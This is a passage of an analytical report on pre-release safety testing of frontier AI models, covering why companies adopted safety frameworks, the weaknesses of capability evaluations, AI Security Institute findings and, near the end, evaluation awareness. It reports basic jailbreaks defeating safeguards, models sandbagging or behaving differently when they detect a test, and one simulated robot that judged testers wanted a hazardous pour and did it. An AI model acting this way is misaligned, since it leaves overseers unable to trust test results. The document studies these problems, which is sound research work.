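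ARC Evals wrote that these policies were meant as a first step for companies "rather than designed for policymakers". This is weaker evidence because the wording was not in the original September post. It comes from a paragraph that ARC Evals revised on 26 October, after readers worried that it was offering the policies as a substitute for regulation.

Governments had some influence too. In its policy, Anthropic also credits emerging government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States, and many of the policy's level 2 measures overlap with the White House commitments. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to Britain, Anthropic welcomed the government's support for the idea, said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies, and then wrote that this "motivated the publication" of its own policy. "This" could mean the government's support or Anthropic's wish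 to set an example. Even if it means the government's support, Britain may have influenced the policy's timing more than its content. The policy runs to more than 20 pages and was developed with substantial help from ARC Evals, so Anthropic is unlikely to have started it in response to a request made that same month.

OpenAI's accounts show that a company can easily present one document as the result of several promises. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) cited the December 2023 framework as progress on OpenAI's promises at Bletchley and at the Seoul summit of May 2024. But the framework was already five months old when the Seoul summit met, and OpenAI said at the time that the new commitments matched "steps we have already taken".

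Policy had a clearer effect on the companies that published frameworks later. At Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and by December 2025 twelve companies had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They included Amazon and Meta, the lowest scorers in October 2023. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, which the companies had accepted as their deadline. This shared timing strongly suggests that the deadline influenced when they published.

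More recently, companies have written some of these documents to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses definitions from the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 to determine which models it covers.

### Which part policy plausibly caused

Of the three kinds of demand, the 2023 policies most affected stated expectations. A few developers had already begun or planned outside testing, and the policies got all the leading companies to promise it publicly. The policies probably did not originate the practice, and Anthropic and OpenAI would very likely have continued some outside testing without them.

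The 2023 policies created few legal consequences for skipping tests, since even the executive order mainly required disclosure. The most important duties now come from the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, and from California's 2025 law. The California law draws partly on work from 2023, since it requires large developers to publish the kind of framework that Anthropic introduced that year. To some extent, then, voluntary policies gave the world the "practice" for binding rules that ARC Evals had hoped they would.

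Policy explains the public budgets and probably the timing of the industry fund. It is much harder to estimate how much donors would have given without it, because some were already paying for this work before July 2023.

### What evidence would settle it

The most useful missing evidence is a record of what each company did before it made its commitments. For every major release since 2022, the record would list the risks tested, who tested them, how many hours they spent and when the company decided to run each test. Policy would be the likely cause of Meta's plans for weapons testing if they first appeared in August 2023, but not if they appeared in February. Wang and colleagues recommended public reports partly to clarify whether companies had changed what they would otherwise have done. The White House had set up no way to monitor such changes.

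Comparing companies that signed the White House commitments with those that did not would give only limited evidence of whether policy caused the demand. xAI and Mistral never signed, but both took part in the Bletchley session on testing, so they were outside the new expectations for only a few months. The companies that signed were also already larger or more interested in safety.

Comparing models within one company would be more informative. A company acting mainly because of its promise would test the models that the July commitments covered and neglect weaker ones with similar risks, while a company acting on its own concerns would test both.

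Donors could help show whether policy prompted their early grants to evaluators by publishing the memos approving them. A grant approved before the White House meeting in May 2023 could not have been a response to the commitments, and a memo for a later grant might show whether the donor expected governments to need the tests.

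## What the tests could show

Plans to test AI models before release rest on the assumption that if a model passes its tests, its developer may release it. The policy texts of 2023 did not state this explicitly, and the British institute refused to declare any model safe. But testing before release rather than after would have little point if the results did not affect the decision to release.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe how the procedure usually works. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm and design "proxy tasks", which are safer or simpler stand-ins for the harmful acts. They then try to get the model to do these tasks. If it succeeds, the developer holds it back or deals with the risk first. If it fails, everyone assumes that it probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to deploy. That assumption is reasonable only if all of the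 following are true:

- The tests measure the abilities that could cause harm.
- The testers brought out the model's full ability.
- The version they tested is the version the company releases.
- The results carry over to real use.
- A bad result would have changed the company's decision.

The last condition is that the company would have held back a model that failed. Outsiders often know only that a company tested a model and then released it, and without this condition they can't conclude that the model passed.

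### Measuring the right thing

Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems*, published a month before the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, describes a misleading test result. Anthropic had tested its models on BBQ, a benchmark for stereotypes that gives a bias score from −1 to 1. Some models scored 0, meaning no bias, and the team thought it had made progress. Then one of BBQ's developers, who worked at Anthropic, asked whether the models were answering the questions at all. They were not, and the company described its results as technically unbiased but completely useless.

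Tests for dangerous abilities can go wrong in the same way. A chatbot that refuses every question about hacking gets the same score as one that knows nothing about it, and so does a capable chatbot whose tools are broken. Testers can catch some of these errors by including a few easy, harmless tasks that any working model should pass. Anthropic caught its error because one of its staff had helped build the test, an advantage most testers don't have.

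Anthropic found that even MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam on which OpenAI had reported GPT-4's score, included questions with no answer and questions with wrong answers marked as correct. Developers also ran the exam in different ways, some of which were known to raise scores, so comparing companies' scores was risky.

An outside group can avoid that problem by testing every model identically, as Stanford University did with a suite called HELM. But Anthropic had trained its Claude models to use a particular text format for conversations, which HELM did not use, and it said the results gave a misleading impression of Claude. Testers therefore have to choose between treating all models alike and testing each one under the conditions in which it does best. Identical treatment is fairer for ranking products, but the best conditions matter more for finding out whether a model is dangerous,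 because a criminal can use whatever conditions work best.

Choosing the proxy task is harder still. Barnett and Thiergart point out that failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if a model would have to succeed at it to cause the harm. A chatbot that cannot find a password on the mock hospital server might still get into a real hospital's network by writing a convincing email to a clerk. The AI Security Institute reported in its early lessons that models' performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area was not enough to judge how much help a model could give in the others.

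Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to test for the methods human criminals would use, if they work with people who know enough about crime or weapons. They do not see how anyone could justify claiming the same coverage for an AI system acting on its own, which might find a method no human had considered. If they are right, a test that finds no danger is better evidence against misuse than against loss of control.

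### Bringing out the full ability

A well-chosen test can still underestimate a model. Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) called evaluation "much more an art than a science" and gave the effect of formatting as an example. In a 2023 study that Apollo cited, Sclar and colleagues found that subtle changes to prompt format could alter the accuracy of some open-source models by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic reported that details such as labeling the options (1) instead of (A), or adding a space before each answer, changed MMLU scores by about 5 points.

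The first figure is the largest gap that Sclar and colleagues found, so it is not typical. But even 5 points can matter when a company has set a threshold. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic treated a 50% success rate on a list of replication tasks as a sign of danger. If formatting affected those tasks as much as it affected MMLU, a model could score 47% with one layout and 52% with another.

Better prompting can also reverse a comparison. In December 2023, Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model had beaten GPT-4 on MMLU when it used a new way of combining several attempts at each question. With a simpler method, in which each model answered 32 times and the majority answer counted, GPT-4 was still ahead. Days later, Microsoft put GPT-4 narrowly in front again by changing only the prompting. Apollo concluded that it was hard to know whether any negative result was meaningful, since a better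 technique might overturn it.

Developers usually know the most about getting good results from their own models, which makes independent testing harder. When Anthropic read ARC's final report on Claude, it realized it could have helped ARC find more concerning behavior if it had known more about ARC's approach. ARC, like most auditors, had limited what it shared so that the company could not prepare for the test. Anthropic's account is one-sided, and developers have an interest in being closer to their examiners. But the account is more credible because Anthropic was admitting that an audit of its own model had probably been too lenient.

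In its early lessons, the British institute asked for a version of each model that does not refuse requests, the ability to fine-tune it, and regular technical discussions with the company's staff. The institute said that, even with its existing methods, it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to match the most a motivated user could achieve. It also warned that testers will overestimate a model if they adjust their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, so it kept the two sets of tasks separate.

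Barnett and Thiergart note that testers assessing misuse only have to get more out of a model than a criminal could, which is feasible if testers can fine-tune it and remove its safeguards while the public can only send it monitored requests. Testers may therefore not need to find the most the model can do. They lose their advantage over criminals when a company publishes the weights, because anyone can then fine-tune the model and take as long as they like.

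### What a clean run of trials rules out

Apollo listed questions that a mature science of evaluation should be able to answer. One was whether a test could support a statement as demanding as "the bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10000 under normal use conditions".

Suppose testers ask the chatbot 100 times for help with an attack on a hospital, and it refuses every time. Call its true failure rate *p*, meaning the share of such requests with which it would help. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is:

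(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 trials falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. Testers who see no failures in 100 trials can therefore say, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 3%. They cannot say it is zero, or even below 1%. More generally, *n* trials without a failure leave a rate of up to about 3/*n* possible at the same confidence level, provided *n* is reasonably large.

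| Trials, all without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

It takes about 30,000 trials without a failure to support Apollo's statement. With one failure, it would take about 47,000. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may not be low enough, since a chatbot that receives a million such requests would help with about 100 of them.

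A computer can run 30,000 short questions cheaply. Human experts cannot test at that scale, and the British institute said that its red-teamers usually tested each scenario only once. They can find problems that no automated test would, but when they find none, that is very weak statistical evidence that none exist.

The calculation also holds only for the conditions tested. If all 30,000 requests were blunt and polite, the results show almost nothing about how the model responds when a user disguises the request. Attackers try many prompts and keep the ones that work, rather than choosing them at random.

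### The British institute's first results

In its first technical results, published on 20 May 2024, UK AISI (2024) showed that most of the safeguards it tested looked fairly good against plain questions but failed against basic attacks. It tested five models that were already in public use, identifying them only by color. When it asked harmful questions directly, most models complied fairly rarely, although the Green model answered up to 28% of one set. When it used basic attacks, such as placing the question inside a prepared template, the four models for which it reported results complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts.

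The attacks did not make the models noticeably less accurate on harmless questions about similar subjects, so the harmful answers were probably accurate too. The institute could not check this directly because its harmful questions had no reference answers for comparison.

In chemistry and biology, the institute asked the models over 600 private questions written by experts. Most of the models did about as well as people with PhDs or relevant work experience, who had web access and up to an hour for each question. This is an impressive result about knowledge, but some of the human comparisons relied on few people. For example, only two experts answered each basic biology question.

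The cyber tests used challenges in which the model had to find a hidden piece of text. The best models solved more than half of the 83 challenges for high-school students but made little progress on the 12 for university students. Solutions to these public challenges could have been in the training data, so the institute also wrote ten of its own. The models did about as well on those, which suggests that they had not just memorized the answers.

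The institute also tested whether models could work as agents on software tasks. Two models completed between 20% and 40% of the tasks that would take a human expert less than an hour, but none that would take more than four hours. The institute ran each version of a long task five times. A model that fails all five runs could still have a success rate of up to 45% on that version, so the evidence from any single task is weak. The evidence from all the long tasks together is much stronger, because the models failed every one.

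AISI stated that its work did not provide "any assurance that a model is 'safe' or 'unsafe'". It gave each developer detailed findings but did not name the models publicly, so the public could not tell which one had answered 28% of the harmful questions without any attack. The results were useful to the companies and other testers but gave customers almost no help in choosing between products.

### The tested version and the real world

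A developer can upgrade a model without renaming it, as happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an earlier test may not cover the version on sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that the problem also arises after release, because some businesses that build products on a model fine-tune it for their own purposes. Fine-tuning can change the model's behavior unpredictably and override its safety features, so part of a test result could stop applying even if the developer released exactly the version that the testers had approved.

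A model's abilities can also grow without any change to the model itself. If someone publishes better software for running AI agents, an old model can do more than it could when the British institute tested it. In its early lessons, the institute suggested testing again after events like this, and after a developer adds tools such as web search or lets customers fine-tune the model. This is sensible, but it makes testing a continuing expense rather than a one-time one.

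Time pressure, however, pushes testers toward even earlier versions. The institute was considering doing most of its testing on stand-in models that would resemble the final one but be available sooner. It admitted that nobody had yet worked out how similar the two had to be.

Even tests of the exact version on sale would not show how people will use it. For *Under the radar?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts from AI developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society between January and April 2024. It concluded that evaluations alone could not establish whether a model was safe in real conditions, because that also depends on the users, the interface design, the tools the model can reach and where it is used. Engineers testing an aircraft engine know fairly well what it will be used for, but people testing a general-purpose chatbot know less, because one person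 may use it for help with homework and another for help with medication.

The gap between test and reality can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. A chatbot may pass a laboratory test and then mislead a frightened patient in a way no tester anticipated. Another model may break into a mock hospital network with no security staff but fail against a real one. Many of the interviewees worried about false alarms as well as missed dangers, because a false alarm wastes investigators' time or keeps an acceptable product off the market.

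The institute's remedy was to test particular products in particular settings, with help from the regulators responsible for them. A health regulator could examine a chatbot for patients much more realistically than a general testing body could. But this would not replace tests of the underlying model, because someone planning a cyberattack may use the model directly rather than through a product that a sector regulator oversees.

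### Whether a bad result changes anything

Through its interviews, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that evaluations pointing to significant risks rarely slowed a model's development or release by much, let alone stopped it. One interviewee said that many companies ran evaluations without deciding beforehand which results would be acceptable, which left executives to decide afterward. Another said that some companies avoided evaluations so that nobody could hold them responsible for flaws discovered later.

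These are anonymous opinions from a small group. The interviewees also gave examples of companies acting on test results. Many mentioned that OpenAI delayed GPT-4 for red-teaming and extra safeguards. Companies had also added filters or restricted a model to approved partners. Anthropic similarly restricted access to Mythos in April 2026. Some interviewees had doubted that a company would ever do more than delay a release. The Mythos case shows that a company can hold a model back from the public, but not that one would abandon a valuable model.

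The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted regulators to have the power to block a release. Without that power, a company that has spent heavily on a model decides for itself whether the test results are bad enough to act on. There is some precedent for strong remedies after an AI system is released. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete its facial recognition data and models, and banned it from using the technology for five years.

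The main objection comes from the same interviews, in which the experts did not think that evaluations would meet the standard for legal evidence. The institute itself ranked exploring risks in general as the most practical use of evaluations at the time, followed by investigating a particular model or company, and then licensing models before release. Apollo had argued in January 2024 that a decision not to deploy a model could cost a company a great deal of money, that the company might fight it in court, and that existing tests could not yet withstand that much scrutiny.

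A compulsory test also gives companies a reason to train their models for it. The Ada Lovelace Institute cited the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, when the carmaker admitted that 11 million of its vehicles had software for cheating on emissions tests. Regulators can make it harder to train for a test by keeping the questions secret, but a company that challenges a ban in court will want to see the questions its model failed.

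Barnett and Thiergart draw the opposite conclusion from the weakness of the tests. They want developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. If the justification is inadequate, they argue, development should stop. The disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof. Because the methods of 2024 could rarely prove a model safe or dangerous, developers could release hardly anything new if they bore that burden, and regulators could block hardly anything if it fell to them.

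If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a hospital network, testers know it has that ability, but if it fails, they may have used the wrong prompt. A reasonable compromise would therefore treat finding a serious danger as a much better basis for blocking a release than finding none is for certifying the model as safe. The bills before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models could work this way, as long as officials do not present every model they don't block as approved.

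Testers need tasks hard enough that a model's success is real evidence of danger. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy judged that existing benchmarks could not "rule in" a risk in this way.

### Better measurements by 2025 and 2026

By late 2025 the British institute, AISI, had a much longer testing record. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 models, the newest from October 2025. The institute usually ran each task ten times on each model.

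| What the institute measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% in mid-2025 |
| Success on simplified steps toward self-replication | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% in summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to break safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

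These figures are good evidence of change over time, because the institute could compare old and new models on similar tasks. They are weaker evidence of any model's best performance. The institute said it often could not fine-tune models and might be underestimating them. In one experiment, its staff spent two weeks improving the software around a leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

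The last row of the table compares only two models, on one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and other kinds of harmful request were often much easier to get through. The strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into them, and more capable models did not reliably have stronger ones.

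The biology tests had improved most clearly. In 2024 the institute had mainly measured what models knew, but it now also had studies of what people could do with them. Non-experts who used a frontier model to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet. The uncertainty was considerable, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34% of the other group had, not 47%. Such studies are much closer to the question policymakers had asked in 2023, which was whether a model makes a dangerous task easier for someone who could not otherwise do it.

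Some findings soon went out of date. The Trends Report found that models still struggled with long simulated attacks on computer networks. By early May 2026, AISI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations.

Concerned about the speed of progress, Open Philanthropy wrote in early 2025 that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". It argued that the benchmarks for dangerous abilities were too easy, that the science behind them was underdeveloped, and that outside testers had trouble getting access, which tighter security would make worse. When FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, came out, the best models scored less than 2%, and OpenAI's o3 soon reached 25%. Evaluators struggled to predict what the next model would do, even though they could measure what the current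 one could do.

Company safety frameworks depend on prediction. A company plans to notice an early warning sign, such as a model completing part of an attack, and to improve its safeguards before a later model can complete the whole attack. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can show in advance how large the gap between the warning sign and the full capability will be, or that there will be one.

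By late 2026 the complaint about access was less serious, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had let outside evaluators in. The tests were also harder. Prediction remained a problem. The possibility that models might deliberately do badly on a test, which Open Philanthropy had mentioned only briefly, had become more pressing.

### Models that recognize a test

Language models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, even though no one designed them to. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and it could make test results a less reliable guide to how a model will behave after release. A model might deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or it might behave well only because it detects signs of a test.

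Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of people using models for real work or conversation. They asked each model questions about these records, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a practical purpose or an assessment. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors.

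A model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or act on it, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit. They also assume that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. Their examples of real use came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's traffic.

Experiments on models' internal workings provide better evidence that awareness can affect behavior. Li and colleagues cite several in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals associated with recognizing a test, and the models' safety-related behavior changed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, mainly argues that safety results can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

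*SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, shows how hard it is to tell whether suspecting a test changes a model's behavior. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when it voiced a suspicion that it was being tested, and in 39% when it did not. The other two open-weight models showed the same pattern. Tests may therefore make such models look safer than they are, but the gap could also arise because models are more likely to suspect a test when the danger is obvious, and they might have behaved well in those cases anyway. The study found no systematic influence of this suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model considered that the right answer in a test might be to refuse, but it decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour the liquid and did so.

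The evidence on sandbagging was more reassuring, at least up to 2025. The British institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no explicit reasoning about underperforming on purpose, though such a monitor misses anything a model leaves out of its written reasoning. In a few cases, models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently. The institute had also confirmed that models could underperform subtly when instructed to, and that its methods for detecting this became less accurate as the tasks got harder.

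Li and colleagues recommend that testers report, alongside each test's results, how easily models can recognize it as a test. Readers could then give less weight to good behavior on a test that almost every model can identify. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which cites an Anthropic document, one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment at all, because the model so often said it was being tested that the results would have been unreliable.
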